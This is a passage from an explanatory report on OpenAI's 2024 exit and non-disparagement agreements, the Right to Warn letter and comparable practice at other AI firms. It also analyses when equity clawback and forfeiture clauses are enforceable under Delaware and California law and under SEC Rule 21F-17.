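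Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender offers and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI explained that the law requires it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included financial data and details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. That is a reasonable argument for excluding competitors' staff, but it does not explain why a former employee who had retired should have a lower selling limit than a current employee. OpenAI said it treated other former employees separately to avoid delaying the sale for current staff, which could justify a later date but not a lower limit.

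Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI would be far from the only private company to play "hardball" over the resale of its shares. OpenAI's threat was more unusual because it made the right to sell depend on a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

In June 2024 OpenAI said it had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the chance to sell equity at the same price, whatever they had signed. This did not rule out unequal treatment, because OpenAI decided who was eligible and could set a much lower limit on how much some people could sell. Vox documented the threat to exclude people who refused to sign, but did not identify anyone excluded for that reason.

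### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than people. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he wanted to say.

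Kokotajlo believed this would cost him all his vested equity. TIME put the amount at about $2 million, and he estimated it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He also said his family was doing fine, so he was better able to take the risk than someone with large debts or a sick child. His public comments about the money helped reveal the agreements.

By refusing, he kept the right to say that he distrusted OpenAI's leadership. But he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could not publish the company's internal test results.

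Kokotajlo decided not to sign the exit agreement when he expected to lose his vested units as a result. About a month later, on 23 May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, so he kept his.

### What Sam Altman said he knew

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality". People close to the company told Piper that they understood it to be a change.

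The next day Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Futurism reported that he also told a staff meeting that he had not known about the clause.

On 22 May Vox published documents that cast doubt on this. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the holding company that managed staff equity. These gave OpenAI the power to cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days, and to decide who could sell units. All three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then the head of personnel, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement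 agreement.

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month before the story broke. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

The signatures prove that Altman approved these powers, but not that he had read the clauses or knew how staff were using them. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. But somebody at OpenAI understood the terms well enough to switch from threatening cancellation to threatening exclusion when a departing employee objected. At the least, the company's leaders gave staff the means to pressure departing employees and failed to check how they used it.

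OpenAI says it never cancelled vested equity, and nobody has publicly contradicted this. The claim is weak reassurance, however, because the company does not need to carry out the threat when most people sign.

### The reversal of May 2024

On 23 May OpenAI sent a memo to former employees and shared it with current staff. The company wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. CNBC reported that OpenAI also said it would not enforce any non-disparagement terms they had signed, or any non-solicitation terms, which stop leavers from recruiting former colleagues. In a public statement, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork.

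OpenAI would release former employees from their promise not to criticise it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI may not have wanted to free them while it remained bound, but it could have offered to release both sides. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated a mutual agreement, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff silent. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees.

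The emails to individuals also differed. Former employees who replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries* quoted two versions. In one, OpenAI wrote that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision", which ended those two obligations but left the rest of the agreement in force. In the other, it wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which covered the whole agreement, but a company can change its intentions. A third person, who said they were told informally by email, pointed out that the original agreement required both parties to sign any change.

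One former employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him, then realised that the secrecy clause might still forbid him to reveal that the agreement had existed. He asked the company for permission to talk about it and received it, but others may not have asked.

The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported their release. It suggested that OpenAI had not contacted everyone. The estimate came from an incomplete list of former staff, not a list of known signatories, and people could have had many reasons for staying quiet. Still, with so few public reports, outsiders could not easily tell who was free to speak.

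### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

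The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws help little, they wrote, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
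- It should let staff report concerns anonymously to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- It should allow current and former staff to raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first principle was broader than OpenAI's promise of 23 May not to cancel vested units. "Hindering" a benefit would also include excluding a critic from a tender offer, delaying her sale or setting a lower limit on how much she could sell.

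The fourth was the most contentious. A company has legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, including details that could help someone misuse a model, and an employee may be wrong about the danger. The signatories accepted part of this objection, agreeing that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed, and should not reveal confidential details unnecessarily. But they wanted staff to remain free to go public until companies had built such a process. It is hard to settle who should judge whether a process is adequate or has failed. The right is worth little if the company decides, but a company can never be sure its secrets are safe if each employee can make that judgment.

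OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and valued debate about the risks of AI. A hotline run for the company does not meet the second principle, which also calls for access to regulators and an independent organisation.

### New rules for selling shares

OpenAI's memo in May did not mention tender offers. Later that month, a former employee asked the company whether it would exclude anyone from them, and under what circumstances. OpenAI had not answered him when CNBC reported on the sale rules on 11 June.

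OpenAI changed its stock sale policies within about two weeks, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Under the new policies, all current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people who had joined competitors could take part in the official offers. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any term that forced holders to sell their units back at fair market value, and to revise its equity documents to match.

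OpenAI still gives current staff priority when holders want to sell more shares than investors want to buy. If investors offered $6 billion, and current staff wanted to sell $7 billion of shares and former staff $2 billion, current staff could take up the whole sale. Former staff would then sell nothing, despite having the same limit. The new rules also did not mention OpenAI's "donation rounds", in which current staff could give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. The company had previously indicated that it would probably exclude former staff from these rounds.

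In July, five US senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other terms that could penalise critics, such as its power to block people from tender offers. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and had updated its documents to confirm that it would not. This did not answer the question about tender offers. The same month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the exit agreements.

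OpenAI appears to have followed its new rules. It applied them in a sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that the plans for its next large sale also included former staff. In that sale, held in October 2025, each seller could sell up to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the maximum, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion and holders sold only about $6.6 billion, so the priority for current staff probably made no difference.

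### Todor Markov's declaration

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their views in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of betraying its non-profit mission. Four of them, including Kokotajlo, had signed the Right to Warn letter under their own names.

One of the others, the researcher Todor Markov, submitted a three-page declaration about the exit agreements. He called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov wrote that the affair made him doubt Altman's honesty on other subjects, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, in which it had promised to develop AGI for everyone's benefit. OpenAI did not comment directly on his statements about Altman.

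Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his view calls for some caution. But he also told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. His accusation is more credible because it went against his financial interest. Still, his declaration mainly added his own conclusion about Altman's honesty rather than new evidence about what Altman had read.

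The court never tested his account. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions.

Under the old agreements, a statement like Markov's could have cost him his OpenAI equity. There are no reports of OpenAI taking action against it.

### Current practice at four companies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, in October 2024. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff can report to government agencies. The Right to Warn signatories wanted staff to have the right to publish confidential information, but the policy does not grant it.

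OpenAI cut its wait for vesting from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it entirely that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). An engineer dismissed after a few months can now keep some equity, but she may still be unable to sell it, because the October 2025 sale required a two-year wait.

Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in vested shares. If OpenAI had required twelve months of service before any shares vested, he would have left with none. Ho said in *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026) that he could not sell until after OpenAI's stock market listing and the lock-up that follows. If OpenAI lists in early 2027 and uses a 180-day lock-up like Anthropic's, he may have to wait until the second half of 2027. Ho was not a whistleblower and did not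 accuse OpenAI of punishing him. He was publicly warning that the company was overvalued while a large part of his wealth depended on its share price.

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024 a LessWrong user wrote that the company had asked at least some staff to sign them, though he knew of no case in which it had withheld vested equity. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained such terms. He said the company had begun removing them in June, that people were free to disclose that they had signed, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

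Anthropic later put a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, a non-disparagement clause must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. That version also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation for doing so. The non-disparagement promise is narrower than OpenAI's removal of the clauses from its standard paperwork, because Anthropic could still forbid criticism of, say, its business practices. But it does address the secrecy that made OpenAI's agreements hard to discover.

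Anthropic's finance chief had to wait a year for equity to vest. New OpenAI staff no longer face that wait, but Anthropic's staff now have a public market for their vested shares.

xAI shortened the wait for employees' equity to vest in summer 2025, Bloomberg Law reported. The company became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and its shareholders received SpaceX stock.

In March 2024 TechCrunch reported that SpaceX's stock agreements let it exclude current and former staff from tender offers for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking its written policies. SpaceX could also buy back vested shares within six months of someone leaving, and could pay nothing for them if it had dismissed the person for cause. A company could try to treat an unauthorised disclosure as a breach of policy, so these terms put whistleblowers' equity at risk much as OpenAI's did.

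SpaceX listed in June 2026, so its shareholders no longer need a tender offer to sell shares. A private company's right to repurchase shares also usually ends when it lists, but staff would need to check their own agreements. xAI's exit agreements are not public.

**Meta** has been public since 2012, so its staff can sell vested shares on the open market except when insider-trading rules restrict them. Its RSUs typically vest every three months, with no one-year wait, so a dismissed employee usually loses all later instalments but at most a few months of equity that she has already worked towards.

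A non-disparagement clause can put a former employee under financial pressure even if the company has no control over their shares. Meta enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director and prominent critic, who had signed it in her 2017 severance agreement. When she published a critical memoir in March 2025, Meta went to private arbitration, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. A British MP later told Parliament that she faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

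Sarbanes-Oxley also requires listed companies, including Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, to have a confidential channel for staff complaints about accounting and auditing. OpenAI will have to create one when it lists. The requirement would usually not cover a report that a model is dangerous.

### Which promises bind the companies

A promise is harder to withdraw once it is in a signed contract than when it is only in a company policy. OpenAI's promises took several forms:

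| Promise | Form | Could OpenAI withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not to cancel vested units | Written notice to former staff; revised documents | With difficulty, for units that have already vested |
| To free leavers from non-disparagement clauses | Individual emails with different wording | With difficulty if the email releases them; more easily if it only states an intention |
| Not to force holders to sell back units | Policy, with a pledge to revise the equity documents | With difficulty once the holder's own contract includes it |
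| Same sales limit for current and former staff | Policy | Probably, before the next sale |
| No non-disparagement clause in standard exit papers | Public statement | Yes, for future leavers |

A written promise can sometimes bind a company even without a new contract. If OpenAI tells a former employee that her equity is safe, and she criticises the company in reliance on that, a court may refuse to let it break the promise. Her case would be stronger if she had kept the notice addressed to her than if she had relied on a spokesperson's remark to a journalist. But she might have to go to court to find out whether the promise is binding, and OpenAI can afford a much longer lawsuit than she can.

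The promise about tender offers is weaker. OpenAI has not promised to hold any particular sale, and it can set new conditions each time. A rule that applies to everyone, such as the two-year wait, can still exclude many people who left recently. The company could also exclude a critic for a different stated reason, such as a breach of confidentiality. A stronger promise would be a contract term giving every equity holder the right to join any sale on equal terms, regardless of what they had said about the company.

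Anthropic's promise about safety concerns is part of a policy that its board can amend. A past severance agreement is still a contract, so someone who signed one would be safer with a written release than with McCandlish's public assurance that Anthropic would not enforce it.

OpenAI also replaced its corporate structure in October 2025, and its investors and staff now hold ordinary stock. Someone who joined in 2022 may therefore have units that became shares under new documents. To know what the company can still do, she needs the current terms of those shares as well as the 2024 memo.

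## When clawback and forfeiture clauses can be enforced

OpenAI gave up its power to cancel vested units before any court ruled on it, but other companies still use similar clauses. Whether a company can enforce one depends mainly on state contract law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies with headquarters in California. Delaware's courts usually enforce whatever people signed, but California limits what an employer can put in a contract. Federal law requires clawbacks in some cases, but making a disclosure isn't one of them.

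### Clawbacks that federal law requires

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies only to the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company. If misconduct forces the company to correct its published accounts (a "restatement"), both must repay any bonus or equity pay they received in the twelve months after the company issued the false accounts. They must also hand over any profit from selling the company's shares in that period. This applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. Only the SEC can enforce the section, so a company cannot use it to retaliate against an executive.

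SEC Rule 10D-1 covers more people and does not require misconduct. Since December 2023, every company listed on a US stock exchange has needed a policy for recovering pay from current and former executive officers after it restates its financial results. The policy applies to pay that depended on financial results or the share price in the previous three financial years, and the company recovers only the amount above what the corrected results would have earned. If a finance chief received a $1 million bonus for reaching a revenue target, and would have received $700,000 based on the corrected revenue, she must repay $300,000. She keeps her salary and any shares that vested only because she stayed at the company.

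An engineer is almost never an executive officer, so neither law gives a company grounds to take her shares. A senior executive who exposes false accounts could still lose money, because her report may lead to a restatement and Rule 10D-1 has no exception for the person who found the error.

### Clauses for "detrimental conduct"

Companies can also write much broader clawback terms of their own. A typical clause lets a board committee cancel an employee's awards or demand repayment if she engages in "detrimental conduct". The definition often includes revealing confidential information, breaking company policy or harming the company's reputation, and the committee may have sole discretion to decide whether she has done any of these.

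Some clauses also restrict where a former employee can work. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) quotes a car-parts company's share agreements, which barred staff from working for any competitor, or for any business "otherwise prejudicial to or in conflict with the interests of the Company". An AI company might try to use such wording against an engineer who joined a group campaigning for stricter regulation, though she could argue that a campaign group is not a business.

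A company can invoke such a clause without mentioning whistleblowing. For example, if an engineer sends a regulator an internal test report, the company can accuse her of copying confidential files and cancel her shares on that ground.

Who has to sue then depends on who holds the shares. A private company keeps its own shareholder register, so it can record her shares as cancelled and wait for her to sue. Once a listed company has delivered shares to her brokerage account, it generally has to sue her to get them back.

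### The Justice Department's clawback programme

Under a three-year pilot programme that the Justice Department's Criminal Division began in March 2023, a company settling a criminal case could reduce its fine by a dollar for every dollar of pay it withheld or recovered from employees responsible for the crime, or from supervisors who knew about it or deliberately ignored it. A company that withheld a $1 million bonus could keep that money and have another $1 million taken off its fine. If it tried in good faith to recover $400,000 and failed, it could still have up to $100,000 taken off.

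Halfway through the pilot, the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note* listed three companies that had received reductions: the chemicals maker Albemarle, the software company SAP and TD Bank. All three had withheld pay rather than clawing it back. Companies had told the department that suing to recover pay could cost more than it brought in.

The programme could have given companies a reason to punish some whistleblowers. People often learn about misconduct because they worked on it or supervised someone who did. Albemarle froze bonuses for employees suspected of misconduct and for those who had seen warning signs and failed to prevent it. A company using a similar test could freeze the bonus of the person who eventually reported the problem, and so reduce its fine. The department's report describes no such case, and one company saw more internal reports after it began considering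 such reports in annual reviews.

The pilot has probably ended. Its three years ran out in March 2026, and on 10 March the department announced its first policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the new policy replaced the separate corporate enforcement policies of the department's divisions. Companies can keep the clawback terms they adopted during the pilot.

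### Delaware lets employees pay to compete

The partnership agreement of Cantor Fitzgerald, a Delaware financial firm, let it withhold future payments from partners who competed with it within four years of leaving. Six partners left for other brokerages in 2010 and 2011, and each lost between about $100,000 and $5 million. They sued, and Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the term was an unreasonable restraint of trade.

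The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2024. It distinguished a ban on competing from a term that makes someone give up a benefit if she competes. Courts check whether a ban is reasonable because it can deprive her of her livelihood. A forfeiture term still lets her compete if she gives up the benefit, so courts enforce it like any other contract term. Lawyers call this the employee choice doctrine. Quinn Emanuel's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024) notes that the court left room for exceptions for "unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances".

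Unlike Cantor's wealthy, senior partners, Robert Rutledge was a plant manager in Lake City, Florida, for LKQ, a car-parts company, on a salary of $109,000. His share agreements required him to forfeit his shares, or repay the money from selling them, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He resigned in April 2021 and soon joined a competitor. LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of share awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

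A federal appeal court asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether *Cantor Fitzgerald* applied outside partnerships. In December 2024 Seitz answered that it did, even though Rutledge had already received the money. The Delaware court did not decide whether LKQ should win, or whether judges should review a clawback so long and severe that it gives an "unsophisticated party" no real choice. A well-paid AI engineer will struggle to show that her clawback is that severe if taking eight years' proceeds from a plant manager did not clearly qualify.

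Seitz described the doctrine as applying when the employee left voluntarily. Similarly, New York does not apply it if the employer dismissed the person without cause, according to Quinn Emanuel. An engineer who resigns in protest may therefore be in a worse position than a colleague whom the company dismisses.

The wording of the term also matters. In *Fortiline, Inc. v. McCall* (Zurn, 2025), a company sought damages from former employees who had broken promises not to compete. It argued that the court should not ask whether the promises were reasonable, because damages, like a forfeiture, only cost the employee money. Vice Chancellor Zurn disagreed, because the employees had promised outright not to compete. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision (*Fortiline, Inc., et al. v. Hayne McCall*, 2026). A company that wants to discourage criticism would therefore do better in Delaware with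 a term that cancels shares after criticism than with a promise never to criticise.

### Would Delaware enforce forfeiture for speaking?

None of these cases involved a whistleblower. An employer could argue that the same reasoning applies because the engineer is free to speak, but agreed to give up her shares if she did. It could add that courts review limits on competition because they restrain trade, and that a limit on speech does not restrain trade.

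But two of the court's reasons for enforcing forfeiture apply poorly to clauses that restrict speech. The court observed that an employee who competes still works in her field, so the public does not lose her services. If a forfeiture clause keeps an engineer from reporting a dangerous model, the public may lose information that nobody else will provide.

The court also noted that competing often pays well. A new employer can pay an engineer more or give her shares to replace those she forfeits. Someone who warns the public about a dangerous model usually gets nothing for it, so she bears the whole loss while other people benefit. Many people in her position would reasonably keep quiet, even if the warning were worth far more to the public than the shares were to her.

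Delaware judges will override a contract only for a public interest "even stronger than freedom of contract". Reporting a crime to the authorities probably meets that test. Telling a newspaper about a danger that isn't illegal may not, because no law gives the engineer a right to do so. Delaware companies that pay staff in partnership units have a further advantage under the state's partnership statute. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies That Forfeiture-for-Competition Provisions Are Distinct from Restrictive Covenants* explains that the statute expressly allows agreements to include penalties and forfeitures.

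### California protects the right to work and earned wages

Michael Muggill left the publisher Reuben H. Donnelley in July 1960, after meeting all the requirements for its pension. He joined a competitor that October, and in December the company's retirement committee cancelled his pension. In 1965, Chief Justice Traynor ruled for Muggill in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp*. California law voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, and the court held that cancelling a pension because its holder competes is such a restraint. Under California law, Cantor Fitzgerald's partners would probably have kept their money.

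*Muggill* protects the right to work, so an engineer can cite it if she loses her shares for joining a competitor, but she needs a different argument if she loses them for giving an interview.

California's Labor Code may block some clawbacks and forfeitures. Section 221 forbids employers to take back wages they have paid, and other sections require them to pay all earned wages promptly when someone leaves. Employers also cannot make staff sign a release to receive wages they are owed. If an engineer's vested shares count as earned wages, a company that cancels them because she refuses to sign a release is breaking the law.

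*Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) limits this argument. David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his pay in restricted stock, which he bought at a discount and would forfeit if he resigned within two years. He resigned before then and lost both the stock and the pay he had used to buy it. The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the company. It treated the stock as a kind of wage, but held that Schachter had not earned it because he had not stayed long enough.

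*Schachter* makes it hard to challenge the ordinary loss of unvested shares. But by the same reasoning, an employee who has met every condition has earned her pay. The employer's best response is to add another condition, such as keeping the company's secrets for two years after leaving, and argue that she has not earned the shares until she meets it. The ruling did not settle whether an employer can postpone "earning" like this for a reason unrelated to work.

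Options are less secure than shares, because a California appeal court held in *Shah v. Skillz* (2024) that they are not wages.

California also restricts some clawbacks directly. In contracts signed since January 2026, an employer generally cannot require a worker to repay money because she leaves. It can reclaim some signing bonuses, but only if the amount owed falls over time and the worker resigned or was guilty of misconduct. An employer that wants a bonus back from a whistleblower therefore has a reason to call her disclosure misconduct.

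### Choosing another state's law

A company can try to avoid California's rules by stating in the contract that another state's law applies. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), the federal appeal court for the Ninth Circuit let IBM rely on New York law when it sought to recover more than $900,000 in option profits from a Californian employee who had joined a competitor. But Cooley's *Non-Competes-Stock Option Forfeitures* notes that this ruling does not bind California's state courts. The Ninth Circuit had relied mainly on its own earlier decisions, whose reasoning the California Supreme Court rejected in 2008.

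Section 925 of the Labor Code now gives employees a stronger defence. If an employer makes someone who lives and works in California accept another state's law or courts as a condition of employment, she can cancel that term, unless her own lawyer helped negotiate it. The section applies to contracts signed or changed since 2017. A company can argue that a share grant is optional rather than a condition of employment. This argument is more plausible for an additional grant in an employee's third year than for the shares in her original job offer, which may have been half her pay.

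### Three arguments against a clause like OpenAI's

A contract needs consideration, meaning each side must give something in exchange. If OpenAI already owed an engineer her vested units, letting her keep them in return for a promise of silence gave her nothing new, so the promise should not bind her.

The company's best reply is that she never owned the units outright. Her original agreement let the company cancel them unless she signed a release, and the company gave up that power when she signed. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary release of legal claims but much weaker for a promise of lifelong silence, which the original agreement did not mention. The company could easily fix this problem by paying her $1,000 to sign, because courts rarely ask whether an exchange was fair.

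A company could instead include the promise of silence in the original grant. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a similar arrangement in *North American Fire v. Doorly*. Alan Doorly had received 300,000 units in return for promises that included keeping information confidential and not competing. The company fired him for setting up a competitor, cancelled all his units and sued to enforce the promises. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because he no longer had anything in return for his promises.

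The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this, holding that courts must judge consideration as of the time the parties sign. Duane Morris' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Restrictive Covenant Consideration Is Measured at Formation* (2026) concludes that an employer can cancel someone's equity and still enforce the promises she gave for it. Foley & Lardner's *Consider This* (2026) reads the decision more narrowly, noting that the court left open whether units the company can cancel are valid consideration. If Duane Morris is right, a whistleblower could lose her shares and still have to keep the promises she made to get them.

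Unfair surprise is a better argument against what OpenAI did, because staff first saw the ban on criticism when they left. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which in California usually means one that is harsh and that the employer imposed unfairly. OpenAI's hidden lifetime ban, with seven days to sign and millions of dollars at stake, is a strong example of both.

OpenAI could have replied that its staff were highly paid, had other job offers and could have asked to see the release before joining. Delaware judges might give that some weight, since they expect sophisticated people to read what they sign. But even careful employees could not have read terms the company had not shown them. Employees mostly lose this objection if a company states the ban clearly in the original grant.

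A company cannot bind staff to silence about a crime, even if it explains the term clearly and pays generously for it. American courts have long refused, on public policy grounds, to enforce agreements to hide a crime from the authorities. California's Labor Code also forbids employers from adopting or enforcing any rule or policy that stops staff from reporting suspected violations of the law to the government.

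The employer's best argument is that this protection covers only some disclosures. It does not clearly cover a report to a journalist or a warning about a danger that breaks no law. It also does not excuse taking far more documents than a report needs. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee copied about eleven gigabytes of company files while preparing a fraud claim on the government's behalf. The Ninth Circuit held her liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement because she had taken so many files without regard to their relevance.

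### One clause under both states' law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a private Delaware company. The grant in her job offer includes this clause, and she signed it without a lawyer:

*If you reveal confidential information or harm the company's reputation within two years of leaving, you forfeit all your shares and must repay anything you received for shares in the previous three years. Delaware law applies.*

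In one hypothetical case, an employee resigns from an AI company with $600,000 in unvested shares, $900,000 in vested shares and $300,000 she received from a tender offer the year before. In her last week, she gives the Justice Department a few emails suggesting that the company lied to a federal agency about its safety tests, which would be a crime. In a second version, she reports no crime but, after leaving, tells a newspaper that the company's model helps people make weapons, citing confidential test results.

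| Money at stake | Delaware law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 unvested | She loses it by resigning | She loses it by resigning |
| $1.2 million in vested shares and sale proceeds, after reporting a crime | She probably keeps it | She very probably keeps it |
| The same $1.2 million, after the newspaper interview | She could well lose it | She probably keeps it |

If she reported the crime, public policy protects her in both states. Her protection is more certain in California because the state's Labor Code specifically protects such reports, and she made hers while still an employee.

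After the interview, a Delaware court would probably start from *LKQ*. She resigned voluntarily, the clause was clear, and she is a well-paid professional who could have hired a lawyer. She could argue that punishing a warning about weapons violates public policy, but the court would have to go further than it has before to agree.

She would therefore want California law, and section 925 probably entitles her to it, because the shares were part of her job offer and she had no lawyer. She could then argue that the vested shares were earned wages. California also generally refuses to enforce a penalty for breaking a contract if the amount bears no reasonable relation to the harm. The clause costs her $1.2 million however much harm she causes, so it looks like a penalty. The company would answer that the clause is a condition of keeping the shares, and Delaware's courts would agree, but California's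 courts tend to look at a term's effect rather than its label.

Even if she wins, the company can still sue her for any loss it can prove from the release of its confidential test results. It would have to sue her to recover the $300,000, but it can cancel the $900,000 in shares on its own register the day after the interview, without first winning a lawsuit. She would then have to sue to get the shares back.

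## Severance agreements and the SEC rule against impeding reports

American courts will not enforce a promise to hide a crime from the authorities, but a departing employee may not know that, or may not want to risk her severance pay to find out. An unenforceable clause can therefore still keep her quiet. SEC Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful for a company even to use such a clause if it could discourage someone from going to the SEC.

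### What the rule forbids

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. Someone whose original information leads to a successful case with penalties over $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money the government collects, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

Rule 21F-17 took effect in August 2011. Its text, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from "communicating directly" with the SEC's staff about a suspected breach of securities law. This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", with an exception for some information that lawyers hold about their clients.

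The SEC treats writing a contract as an "action" under the rule. It has penalised companies that never tried to enforce the clause in question, even when it knew of no one who had stayed silent because of the clause. This reading is sensible because people who decide not to contact the SEC rarely tell it so. If the SEC had to find a silenced employee before acting, it would struggle most to penalise the companies whose clauses were most effective.

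### Deferred pay at D. E. Shaw

The hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw, which managed about $109 billion, combined several restrictions. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), from 2011 to 2019 the firm made new staff promise not to share confidential information with outsiders unless the firm authorised it or the law required it. Confidential information included anything they learned at work that could harm the firm if disclosed, which would cover most evidence of fraud. The agreement made no exception for staff who chose to report to the SEC.

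The firm put more pressure on people when they left. About 400 had to sign a release to receive deferred pay and other benefits, which were sometimes worth millions of dollars. The release said that they had not complained about the firm to any government agency. Someone who had already complained to the SEC had to either sign a false statement or give up the money, and asking the firm to delete the statement would reveal the complaint. Holland & Knight (2023) reported that CBRE, a Texas-based property company, made severance pay conditional on a similar statement between 2011 and 2022.

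Some people who resigned from D. E. Shaw also faced a clawback. If they refused to sign the release after receiving deferred pay, the firm's terms required them to return the money and pay its legal costs of recovering it.

In 2017, after the SEC had penalised several other companies, D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff that none of its agreements stopped them from reporting to regulators. It put the same message in policies that they had to acknowledge every year. But it kept using the old release until June 2023, by which time the SEC was investigating. The SEC still found that the firm had broken the rule, and the firm paid $10 million. An AI company that promises in a memo to ignore its old clauses, but leaves them in its contracts, would take a similar risk.

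The technology company NeuStar threatened its former staff more openly, through severance agreements that forbade any communication with the SEC or other regulators that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company. Anyone who broke this promise could lose all but $100 of their severance, according to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016). It is hard to report a fraud without disparaging the company that committed it, so the clause effectively banned reporting. At least 246 people signed these agreements between 2011 and 2015. NeuStar settled for $180,000.

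The SEC found that NeuStar's terms had deterred one former employee and that D. E. Shaw's had at first discouraged another. These numbers are almost certainly too low, because the SEC would mostly learn about people who eventually spoke to it.

### Signing away a whistleblower award

In most of the recent cases, the restriction is less obvious because the agreement allows the employee to report to the SEC but requires her to give up any award she might receive for doing so.

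If an engineer reports that her company lied to investors and the SEC collects $20 million, she could receive between $2 million and $6 million. That would more than replace the $1.7 million in unvested shares she might forfeit if she were dismissed after two years. If she has waived the award, she may expect to lose the shares and receive nothing in return.

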